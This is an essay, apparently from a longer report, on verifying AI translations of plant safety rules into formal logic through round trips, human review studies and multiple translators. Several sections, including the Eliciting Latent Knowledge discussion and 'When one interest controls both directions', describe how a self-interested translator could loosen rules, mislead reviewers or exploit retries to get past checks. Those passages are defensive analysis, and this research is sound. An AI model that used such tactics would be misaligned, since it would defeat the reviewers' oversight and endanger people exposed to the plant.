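The most thorough test of round trips on real rules is in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026). A language model translated each written rule into logic and back into English, then, as an extra step, translated that English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. The test used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators.

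When the two versions disagreed, a language model judged which of the three steps had first lost the meaning. The translator redid that step and everything after it, up to three times.

| Rules | Translator | Equivalent before repair | After repair | After repair, Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | (same) |
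| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

A round trip often fails because of an error in a later step rather than in the translation under review. Claude attributed 55% of the traffic failures and 60% of the wildlife failures to the last step, the second translation into logic. Repairing that step changes only the check, so the rule that then passes is the same one that failed before. These diagnoses are also unreliable. GPT attributed the failure to the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses, but its first-round share fell from 84% to 9% after the team removed the instruction to examine the steps in order.

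A more serious weakness of a pass is that the solver compares the two formal versions only with each other, never with the written rule. Suppose the first translation of the alarm rule leaves out gas and keeps only "shut down within 60 seconds of a smoke alarm". The English version describes that translation accurately, the second translation reproduces it, and the solver finds the two equivalent. The mistake passes because every later step preserves it. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using a dropped condition as their example, and advise against using even passing output in safety-critical systems without independent expert review.

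The comparison can also miss errors in the vocabulary. Both translations into logic used the same list of nearly 200 predicates, so a badly defined one would affect both versions equally. The English versions tended to repeat the predicates' names word for word, so a changed definition of "occupied" would go unnoticed.

To see whether passing rules had kept their meaning, the team used a separate, much smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. It classed about 16% of the passing rules as contradicting the original or unrelated to it, against about 29% of the failing ones. The gap existed before any repair, at 15% against 24%. A pass therefore seems to be some evidence of faithfulness, but these figures aren't error rates, because the small model has known weaknesses on legal text. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions or concepts missing from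 the vocabulary probably cause errors in several steps at once. That would make the check useful for the merged alarm, because where the vocabulary lacked a concept, the two formal versions tended to contain different substitutes and disagree.

An appendix reports a human evaluation. One of the authors, who has formal-methods training, read 25 rules with their formalizations without knowing which had passed:

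| Round trip | Rules | Faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Flaws were more common among the rules that failed the round trip (three of 11) than among those that passed (one of 14), but this is very weak evidence that the check works. If the four flawed rules had been scattered at random among the 25, at least three would have landed in the failing group about 21% of the time. One flaw in 14 passing rules is also compatible with a true rate of almost 30%. Since the annotator found no seriously unfaithful translation, the sample can't show that the round trip catches one. It does suggest that false alarms are common, because eight of the 11 failing rules were fine.

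### A back-translator that has never seen the requirement

The check has to compare the new rule with the original, and whoever describes the new rule shouldn't know what it is supposed to mean. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement, and a separate model, the judge, compares that translation with the requirement.

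In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal contract keeps everything from the first position to the second-last, so it removes the last element instead. A model that had just read "remove the front element" might easily miss the error in the index. The blind back-translator reported that the result contained all elements except the last one, and the judge spotted the conflict.

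The team tested the method on 3,234 items in four formal languages (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Dafny). Each item pairs a requirement with a formal text that is either faithful or defective. About a third are harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge can't score well merely by noticing that the text was edited. The score is the average of the share of faithful items that the check accepts and the share of defective items that it rejects.

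| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with claimcheck's guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The round trip is most fairly compared with the second row, where the single call is given the same list of harmless rewrites and common faults. The round trip scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than that single call.

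Most of that gain comes from accepting more faithful items, which matters less to a reviewer worried about loosening. On Lean, the round trip caught 88.4% of the defects and the informed single call caught 95.9%, so the round trip missed nearly three times as many. It also missed slightly more on Isabelle and Rocq, and slightly fewer on Dafny. The Lean result deserves the most weight because about half of its defects were a changed number or an altered inequality, which is similar to raising a limit from 80 to 89. Most defects in Isabelle and Rocq negated the whole statement, which is easy to notice.

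The advantage also shrinks as judges improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, the round trip came within a point of the informed single call in all four languages. In that experiment, the round-trip judge also saw the formal text, so the fully blind version might do somewhat better with a strong judge, but the team didn't report that combination.

When Amster and colleagues let the back-translator see the requirement, detection of defects fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The back-translator had no incentive to produce a match, so reading the expected answer was enough to cause the drop.

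Keeping the back-translation blind requires removing hints about the intended meaning. In an early version of the test, claimcheck's input included labels that recorded how each item had been made, and the team discarded those results. In a safety specification, a comment such as "keeps all water below 80 °C" above the mean rule would give the back-translator wording to copy. The reviewer should remove comments, replace suggestive variable names with neutral ones, and supply the definitions separately.

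### An experiment in which the round trip lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, compared a round trip with a direct judge on Lean translations of problems from China's university entrance exam. Human annotators had labelled the translations, and one model, DeepSeek-V3, did all the automated work. The direct judge won on F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
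|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |

The paper doesn't make clear which items count as positive, and the implications for safety depend on this. If the positives are faithful translations, the round trip rejected half of them, but only 7% of the translations it accepted were defective, against 27% for the direct judge. In that case it let through about a tenth as many defective translations as the direct judge, and a safety reviewer might well prefer it. If the positives are defective translations, the round trip missed half of them and would be a poor safeguard. The paper's remark that the round trip missed many inconsistencies supports the second reading, but its later discussion of false positives fits the first.

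So the result doesn't contradict claimcheck as sharply as the F1 scores suggest. The two studies also used different judges and different kinds of error. The Mathesis statements contained mistakes translators had made, whereas the claimcheck team created most of its defects by rule.

Yu and colleagues trained the Mathesis translator partly to prefer statements that a prover could prove, which is the kind of incentive that favours loose specifications. Both it and an older translator sometimes produced statements whose conclusion was "True", and some of these passed the team's judge, which scores a translation condition by condition. The paper doesn't establish that the training caused these statements. A plain description of such a statement ought to expose the problem, because it would have to show that nothing follows from the conditions.

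### What ten tries do to the check

Repeated attempts wear down a round-trip check just as they wear down a judge. If the check catches a share d of defective translations, the chance that at least one of n defective versions passes is

1 − dⁿ

With claimcheck's 88.4% on Lean and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.884¹⁰, or about 71%.

| Tries | Informed single call (d = 95.9%) | Blind round trip (d = 88.4%) |
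|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 31% |
| 5 | 19% | 46% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% |

The calculation assumes that every version is defective, that the check has the same, independent chance of catching each one, and that real defects are about as hard to spot as those in the benchmark. To keep the chance of missing at least one below 5% over ten tries, the check would have to catch 99.5% of defective versions.

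An honest translator does far less damage by retrying. Suppose 22.2% of its versions are defective, the failure rate of the best agent in *Verus-SpecGym*. The claimcheck figures for Lean imply that the round trip accepts about 87.4% of faithful versions and 11.6% of defective ones. The share of accepted versions that are defective is then

(0.222 × 0.116) / (0.222 × 0.116 + 0.778 × 0.874) ≈ 3.6%

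and it stays the same however many tries the translator needs. The 71% arises only because the translator never offers a faithful version. A reviewer therefore needs some idea of why the translator is retrying, as well as how often.

The independence assumption can fail in either direction, and *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) shows one of them. It used GPT-4 to check whether a program's code, description and formal contract agreed. One of its six checks wrote a new description from the contract and compared it with the original. On 60 programs with weakened contracts, a single run of this check rejected 24. With up to ten runs, accepting any success, it still rejected 13. If the runs had been independent, it would have rejected almost none. Some defects are evidently easy to see every time, so repeating the check on the same text raises a bad translation's chance of passing by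 less than the formula predicts.

A translator that learns from each refusal could get defects past the check more often than the formula predicts, because it can move towards the kind of defect that the check misses. The miss rate also depends on the subject matter. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) tested a language-model judge that compares each formal statement with its source sentence. The judge missed 9.8% of unfaithful statements on one set of mathematics problems and 73.3% on another. A detection rate from a published benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well the check works on rules for a water tank, so the reviewer should insert known defects into the plant's own specification and count how many the check finds.

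A check can also do harm by rejecting a faithful translation, because the translator then has to produce another, which may be defective and pass. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sequence of candidates, adding a check can increase the number of wrong translations that pass by at most the number of correct ones it rejects. In the Texas study, most of the failing rules that the annotator read were faithful, so sending every failure back for a new translation would have risked replacing faithful translations with defective ones.

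One remedy is to reverse Clover's rule and reject a translation if any of several runs flags it. If two runs of the Lean check erred independently, both would miss a defect about 1.3% of the time, but at least one would flag about 24% of faithful translations. It seems better to send flagged translations to a person than to request new versions automatically.

### When one interest controls both directions

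If the same model does both translations, the second can hide a mistake in the first. A model that takes "water temperature" to mean the average will translate a limit on water temperature into a limit on the mean, then translate that back into a limit on water temperature, which matches the original. Using a different model for the second translation reduces this risk, although both models can misread the specification in the same way.

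If the translator and back-translator share an interest in getting a specification accepted, a match between the back-translation and the original is not evidence that the specification is correct. A back-translator trying to get the mean rule accepted can describe it as "the water must stay at or below 80 °C". The judge in claimcheck's best-scoring version sees only the description and the requirement, so it would accept this description however capable it was. None of these experiments included a back-translator that was trying to produce a match. The loss of 6.0 to 8.8 points from merely seeing the requirement is probably a lower bound on the loss such a back-translator could cause.

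One defence against an unreliable back-translator is to show the judge the formal text as well. This lowered claimcheck's scores by 1.4 to 4.5 points, so the team treats it as the weaker version. But the scores fell because the judge wrongly rejected more items that were faithful. The published figures imply that detection of defects held steady on Dafny and rose in the other three languages, by roughly 4 to 6 points on Lean. For a reviewer who distrusts the back-translator, the extra false alarms are worth accepting.

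The method Amrollahi and colleagues used can also test the English description of the new specification. If an independent translator turns the English back into logic and a solver finds the result equivalent to the new specification, the description is probably accurate. If the description misstated the mean rule as a limit on the whole tank, the translation back into logic would contain that limit and the solver would find a mismatch. The check can't show whether the first translation was right, but it is well suited to testing the description, provided that the vocabulary defines its terms fully.

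The translator must also be unable to change the original requirement. In one group of Clover programs, Sun and colleagues weakened the description and the contract together. With ten runs, the check that compares those two texts rejected only 4 of 60 programs, because the texts now largely agreed. Clover still rejected all 60, because its other checks included the unchanged code. Amster and colleagues left this group out of their benchmark because a matching pair can be faithful by their definition and still wrong. A translator that is allowed to "clarify" the written requirement while updating the formula can also produce a pair that matches but is wrong, so the reviewer should compare the back-translation with a copy of the requirement from before the revision.

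## Ask people to approve the specification again

The specification "Keep the water at or below 80 °C" is ambiguous about which water it covers. A person eventually has to decide whether the limit is meant to protect the lining, cap the total heat or prevent scalding. A proof can't settle this, because it relates one text to another, and the limit's purpose may not be written in either.

Sometimes the reviewer can settle the decision with evidence, by consulting the original hazard analysis or calling the engineer who set the limit. If the records are gone and nobody remembers, the reviewer is making a new rule, whatever is written on the form. The approval should therefore state whether the reviewer is confirming that the rule always required this or deciding that the plant should require it now. Someone can check a confirmation against the records, but a new requirement needs approval from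 a person with the authority to accept the risk. If the form doesn't separate the two, a loosened rule can enter the specification labeled as a correction.

Deciding who has the authority to approve the specification is also difficult. People who draw water from the tank could be scalded, so they have a stake in the temperature limit that the plant's operator may not share. ARIA lists this among its open problems. It wants methods that let the people affected by a specification deliberate about acceptable risk, and that combine their preferences when they differ.

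### Four ways to present one change

Suppose the translator has turned T ≤ 80 into the mean rule. A reviewer could see that change in any of these forms:

| Form | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Full formula | always (T_top + T_bot)/2 ≤ 80 |
| Translator's summary | "The 80 °C limit still applies and now takes both temperature readings into account." |
| List of changes | "Rule 1: T replaced by (T_top + T_bot)/2" |
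| Single case | "Top 90 °C, bottom 60 °C: acceptable?" |

The summary is accurate, but the translator decided what to mention and left out the choice of the mean over the maximum. A busy reader would probably approve it and might even think the rule had become stricter, since it now uses two readings.

The formula and the list of changes both show the average, but the reviewer still has to work out what an average permits. The single case shows one example, so an engineer who knows that the lining fails at 90 °C can immediately say whether it is acceptable, without reading any formula.

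A case settles only one state, though, and somebody has to choose which one. A list of changes to the specification alone can be empty even when its meaning has changed, as happened with "occupied", so the list also has to cover the world model's definitions. Of the four, only the full formula, with every definition expanded, leaves nothing out. That would be a strong argument for showing it, but people don't read formulas well.

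### How well people read formal rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each specification was written in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, and limited the routes the blue team could take. Participants saw the starting position and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

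Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every one valid could expect to score about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Such a specification is too loose, which is the fault a safety reviewer most needs to find.

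Participants saw the cases as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Most of the others had never seen the notation, and the game was new to everyone, so a safety engineer reading rules for a familiar plant should do better than 45%, though how much better is unknown.

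Trained readers also misread short formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested two groups of students who had taken a course on linear temporal logic, a simpler relative, and 29 researchers who had used it. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When writing formulas from English, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. Approvers have to read formulas, which both groups did with fewer errors than writing them.

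Readers commonly made the mistake of assuming an "always" that wasn't in the formula, which matters a good deal for safety rules. In this logic, a formula without "always" constrains only the first moment. "T ≤ 80" limits the temperature only at the start, whereas "always T ≤ 80" limits it throughout. Four of the researchers made this mistake with a formula of the form "if the light is red, it is red three steps later", which applies only if the light is red at the first moment. If a translator dropped the "always" from the alarm rule, the deadline would apply only to an alarm at the first moment, and a fair number of expert readers might still approve the rule.

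Students had even more trouble with "until." In this logic, "The heater stays off until an operator resets it" requires that an operator eventually resets it. About half of the 57 students in the larger group and nine of the 11 in the smaller one overlooked that requirement at least once. They would have approved the rule without realizing that a plant violates it if the heater stays off forever.

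### Faulty assertions that programmers accepted

The studies above used specifications from people. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written ones. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion, a condition that the function's output must satisfy. They had to assume the function was right and say whether the assertion described it correctly.

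The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught.

In the worst example, the function returned the elements that two lists share, without repeats. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the error.

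An approval at these rates is weak evidence. Suppose 22.2% of translations are faulty, the failure rate of the best agent in *Verus-SpecGym*. Reviewers would accept 51.0% of the faulty ones and 73.9% of the rest, so the faulty share of what they approved would be

(0.222 × 0.510) / (0.222 × 0.510 + 0.778 × 0.739) ≈ 16%

Human review would have lowered the share of bad translations from 22% to 16% but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

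The figures don't apply directly to loosened specifications. The experiment counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected some valid output, which makes it too strict. Assertions that were too loose counted as correct, and only a separate rating of how completely the assertion described the function captured looseness. Those ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. People seem to have some sense of when a specification is too loose, but hardly enough to rely on.

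Kaufman and Murali had expected plain-language comments to help, but comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. When comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3%, against 62.7% with no comment, and confidence went up. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments. A summary that conceals a loosening has the opposite fault, because it describes a stricter requirement than the formula contains. The experiment also tested comments of that kind and found no significant loss of accuracy, but no benefit either.

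Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. Siu and colleagues connect the lean towards approval in their own experiment with older findings that people take longer to process negative cases and avoid the effort. If they are right, automation bias can't be the whole explanation, and warning reviewers not to trust the AI will achieve less than giving them an easier question.

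### Judging single cases

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers an easier question, which one of five programs suggested by a language model was correct. Each person did three such tasks: one with the programs alone, one after saying whether each of two example tests should pass, and one after supplying the expected output of those tests. The system removed any program that conflicted with their answers.

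| What the programmer did first | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judged each test as pass or fail | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the output of each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the 84% differs significantly from the 40%. Some of the gain came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers removed one or two bad ones and left three or four. The reviewers also reported much less mental effort, and the extra questions didn't add to the total time.

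Showing people a suggested answer evidently helps when it is right. One test called for the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. The answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer confirmed it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a 3 if it had been displayed, although in another task every participant rejected two displayed answers that were wrong. When the translator gains from a particular verdict, it is safer to present the case without a suggested answer and have a second person judge it independently, which should catch mistakes like answering 3.

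Prasad, Austen and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, takes several candidate formulas and shows people pairs of concrete cases on which the candidates differ. They recruited online participants with programming experience, 50 to a group. One group chose a formula from the list of candidates. Two other groups judged cases, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The first four problems below concern patterns in text, and the last three concern who may open or edit which files and machines.

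| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting files | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

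People did better in every row when they judged cases, though the differences for variable names and network equipment could be due to chance. Showing them the formulas as well made no significant difference. Thirteen people in the first group said they regularly used this kind of text pattern, but none of them solved both the first problem and the dates.

The dates row matters most to a reviewer who distrusts the translator, because none of its candidates was right. About two-thirds of the people who judged cases ended up rejecting every candidate, compared with a quarter of those who read the list. A translator that offers only the mean rule and the T_top rule for the tank also leaves people without a correct candidate. PICK selects a candidate only after people approve at least one case that it accepts (four in these experiments), even if all its rivals have failed. While judging those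 cases, people may come across a state such as a bottom temperature of 100 °C.

People misjudge cases too. In early trials, PICK dropped a candidate after one verdict against it, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the correct one. This happened less often when PICK required two verdicts against a candidate.

After their participants did poorly, Siu and colleagues suggested exploring three remedies: showing several specifications and asking which is right, showing example behaviour alongside the specification, or rewriting the specification in an equivalent form that people find easier to use. In PICK's experiments, people who chose from a list of formulas scored poorly on the hard problems, which suggests that offering a choice of specifications isn't enough without examples.

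These experiments all gave people a clear requirement and had a known right answer, so nobody had to decide what a rule was for. An engineer who is asked about (90, 60) without knowing why the limit exists may guess. The possible answers must therefore include "I don't know", and when an engineer chooses it, someone should consult the hazard analysis.

### What a translator learns from approval

Approval is weaker evidence if developers also train the translator on reviewers' verdicts. The best-known version of this argument is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

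"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system's internal predictions may reflect the theft even though the footage looks normal, so its owners train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They score its answers against the judgment of people who have watched the footage.

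Two different reporters would do well in this training. One translates the system's information into plain language. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers agree whenever people can see the truth. When the footage misleads people, training penalises the first reporter for its correct answers, so it favours the reporter that imitates human belief.

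A translator of specifications could likewise learn to produce whatever rule reviewers will take to be faithful, instead of the rule that is faithful. Kaufman and Murali's results show that training might barely distinguish between the two. For a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together, 77% of the programmers accepted the correct assertion and 82% accepted the incorrect one. Only about 14 people judged each assertion on average, so the 5-point difference isn't meaningful. But rewarding a translator for approval would not have favored the correct assertion.

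Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and they kept returning to the reporter that imitates people as a counterexample. They didn't claim that such a reporter will appear in practice. They considered penalising complexity or computing time, which should favour the honest reporter if honesty is easier to learn than simulating a human observer. But they noted that simulation could be the simpler option if the system's own concepts are far from human ones, because the system would then need a long translation to be honest and only a moderately good model of people to be convincing. That seems unlikely for a tank with two temperatures, but it is harder to dismiss for a world model with millions of learned variables.

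Another reply is to give the reviewers better tools, so that fewer things fool them. This helps, but they can still be fooled when the system has information that they can't see even with those tools.

For specifications, the best reply is that anyone can examine the text, unlike the contents of the vault. A solver can determine that the mean rule accepts (90, 60), whatever the translator believes or reports. The argument still applies to facts about the plant. The system may have learned from data whether, and how often, the bottom of the tank gets hotter than the top, something the reviewer has not learned. A thermometer at the bottom is better than asking the translator, because training may have shaped the translator's answer to be believed.

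None of the experiments in this section trained a translator on human approval. Huang and colleagues looked for a translator that had learned to fool an AI judge and didn't find one, but their run was short and used a small model. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping reviewers' verdicts out of the translator's reward, or by rewarding it only on translations that somebody has investigated at length.

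### Points that the source leaves open

Reviewers can't spend that long on every clause, so they need a way to find the clauses whose meaning the source leaves open. It would help if an AI system could find them. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a closely equivalent task in mathematics.

A textbook statement often depends on something said chapters earlier. In one of their examples, a theorem about a space V holds for both real and complex numbers, because the book announced that convention at the start. A Lean version that covers only complex numbers is therefore too narrow, but nobody could know this from the theorem alone. (Experts had accepted that version into an earlier benchmark, and other experts later corrected it.)

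The team took 146 pairs of statements, removed the surrounding text and asked the models to judge whether each Lean version was faithful. For 85 of the pairs, the right answer was that nobody could tell. GPT-6 Astra, which did best, gave that answer for 28.2% of them and called 25.5% faithful and 46.3% unfaithful.

The team also gave Astra two complete versions of each of the 85 pairs, one with a context that made the Lean statement faithful and one with a context that made it unfaithful. Astra judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. It could apply either reading once someone stated it, so lack of skill doesn't explain why it usually supplied its own assumption and reached a firm verdict when nobody stated one.

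The limit T ≤ 80 in a model with two temperatures is this kind of case. An AI reviewer could easily assume that "water temperature" means the average, find that a rule limiting the average fits, and report that the translation is faithful. If a specification had 20 clauses that were ambiguous in this way and the 28.2% rate applied to them, the AI system would send about six to a person. The rate could be better or worse for engineering rules.

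A cruder test catches more. A program can list every clause that uses a variable the revision split, merged or redefined, including variables that appear only inside another definition. Each of these clauses goes to people unless the solver proves that all the plausible mappings yield the same rule. People will have to review some clauses that turn out to be fine, but the test doesn't depend on any system identifying its own assumptions.

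ARIA is funding tools for this stage through a programme due to end in 2027. It wants software that shows reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, helps people put unstated requirements into words, and records where each choice came from. ARIA's earlier description of the programme also mentions AI assistants that help people inspect sample trajectories (simulated runs of the system), either as a spot check or to search deliberately for failures. ARIA's stated aim is for a small team to be able to reliably audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

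A record of where each choice came from would be especially useful for the tank, because the entry for the mean rule would have to include a reason. Software that directs reviewers' attention is riskier, because it also determines what they don't look at. The translator's operator shouldn't control this software, and reviewers should examine some of the clauses it ranked as safe.

### Two hundred changed clauses

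Suppose a revision changes 200 clauses. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment a person spent 133.5 seconds on each item, so one reading of all 200 would take

200 × 133.5 s ≈ 7.4 hours

The study's pilot participants began to lose attention after ten items, which suggests splitting the review into 20 sittings of about 22 minutes each. Safety clauses probably take longer to review than assertions about short functions.

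Suppose ten of the 200 clauses were faulty. A reviewer who performed like those programmers would reject about five of them, along with about 50 of the 190 good ones. Someone would then have to investigate about 55 rejected clauses to find about five faulty ones, and the remaining faulty clauses would already have been approved.

It makes more sense to let the solver go first. Say it proves 150 clauses equivalent to the old ones, in both directions, and none of their terms has changed meaning. The remaining 50 go to people as single cases. With three cases per clause, two minutes per case and two people judging independently, the work comes to

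50 × 3 × 2 min × 2 people = 600 minutes

or five hours each, in 15 sittings of ten cases. Two people reading all 200 clauses would need 7.4 hours each, so the saving in time is modest. The larger benefit is that they answer questions that people answer better.

Reviewers should start with the clauses that the new model can't express faithfully, like the merged alarm, because they may have to send the model back, which would waste any work done on the rest. They should then review the clauses whose meaning is open, followed by any clause that uses a redefined term, even if its wording is identical. The clauses for which the solver found a state that the new rule accepts and the old one forbids should come next. Clauses that have only become stricter can come last, in case reviewers tire or run short of time, but someone should look at them before the plant runs, while the operators can still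 ask for a proper translation. Within each group, a gas deadline should come before a rule about energy use.

The 150 equivalent clauses need only a random sample, mainly to check that the definitions behind them really are unchanged.

Reviewers' confidence barely predicts their accuracy, so the plant needs another way to measure it. The person running the review can mix ten clauses with known faults into the real ones, including a missing "always", a limit raised from 80 to 89 and a narrowed definition, and remove them afterwards. A reviewer who approves five of the ten has done about as well as the programmers did, so that reviewer's approval of the real clauses deserves little weight.

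## Use several translators, combine the checks and decide

Each of the four checks misses some loosened rules, and a translator that gains from a looser specification may produce the ones that get through. A plant can lower this risk before running any checks by controlling who translates, what the translator learns while working and how many tries it gets.

### Who does what

The AI system that translates the specification should not be the one that later runs the plant, and its developer should not have trained it with rewards for successful proofs. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a system to translate English into temporal logic, using verification outcomes as the reward. This may well improve everyday translation, but a reviewer of safety rules should ask for a translator trained without such rewards.

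Giving the two jobs to separate copies of one model separates them only weakly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and attack, and argues that models of the same origin share weaknesses, so some defects get past every stage. A copy of the controller may also have the controller's objective, which is the incentive the separation was meant to remove.

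The reviewer should freeze the translation before anyone checks a control plan against it. Otherwise, a failed proof can show the translator which clause blocked the plan, and the translator can change that clause to let the plan pass. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project that follows this order when translating mathematics into Lean. AI agents write the formal statements, the team checks them, and an agent tries to prove them only after the wording is frozen.

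Freezing also makes exact comparison useful again. Once people have accepted the new text, a program can reject any proof that refers to a different one, as Ma and colleagues' audit does. If a failed proof exposes a real mistake in the translation, the reviewer has to reopen the translation. The corrected version counts as another attempt and goes through every check again.

Someone has to keep a record of every rejected attempt, with its text, the check that rejected it and the reason. Without this record, nobody can tell an approval on the first try from one on the tenth. The reviewer's own staff should run the translator, because an operator could otherwise run it 50 times in private and submit the most convenient result. The record also shows whether the mistakes lean the same way. If seven rejected versions were all too loose on the gas alarm, the reviewer should check that clause very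 carefully in the eighth.

Mei and Douglas log each correction to a statement, and a statement that fails a check needs a written entry explaining why. An AI auditor may make simple repairs, but the repaired statement has to pass the checks again. Only a human expert can approve a statement that still fails.

### Joining several translations with "and"

Suppose three systems translate the same clause separately, as φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. The plant can adopt

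φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃

which accepts a state only if all three translations accept it. The joined rule is loose only in states where all three are loose. One faithful translation is enough to keep a state forbidden, even if the reviewer can't tell which of the three is faithful.

On the tank's 25 states, the mean rule and the T_top rule each accept six states that the maximum rule forbids. If a state must pass both rules, only three of these are accepted: those with the top at 60 °C and the bottom at 90 °C or 100 °C, and the one with the top at 70 °C and the bottom at 90 °C. So combining two translations that are too loose can remove some of their errors, provided they wrongly accept different states.

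The "and" that combines the translations has to join whole rules rather than the definitions inside them. Suppose a rule turns the heater off when a room is occupied, and one translator defines "occupied" by a staff badge reader and another by a motion sensor. Joining the definitions gives a rule that turns the heater off only when both sensors detect someone, which is looser than either translation. Joining the rules turns the heater off when either sensor detects someone.

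If each translator loosens a given clause with probability 0.1, and they do so independently, all three loosen it with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But suppose 30% of loosenings have a cause that affects all three translators at once, such as an ambiguity in the source. The probability is then roughly

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.03

which is 30 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, and a fourth translator would do nothing about that.

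Engineers used this principle long before language models. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes this example and a project in which two teams independently wrote formal specifications, which were checked mathematically for consistency before anyone wrote the software.

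### How often separate authors make the same mistake

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

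About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the written requirements, which an earlier project had already debugged.

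Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using agents from different vendors often did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

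Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed failures that only one program in a group made, and the remaining failures apparently came from the shared mistake.

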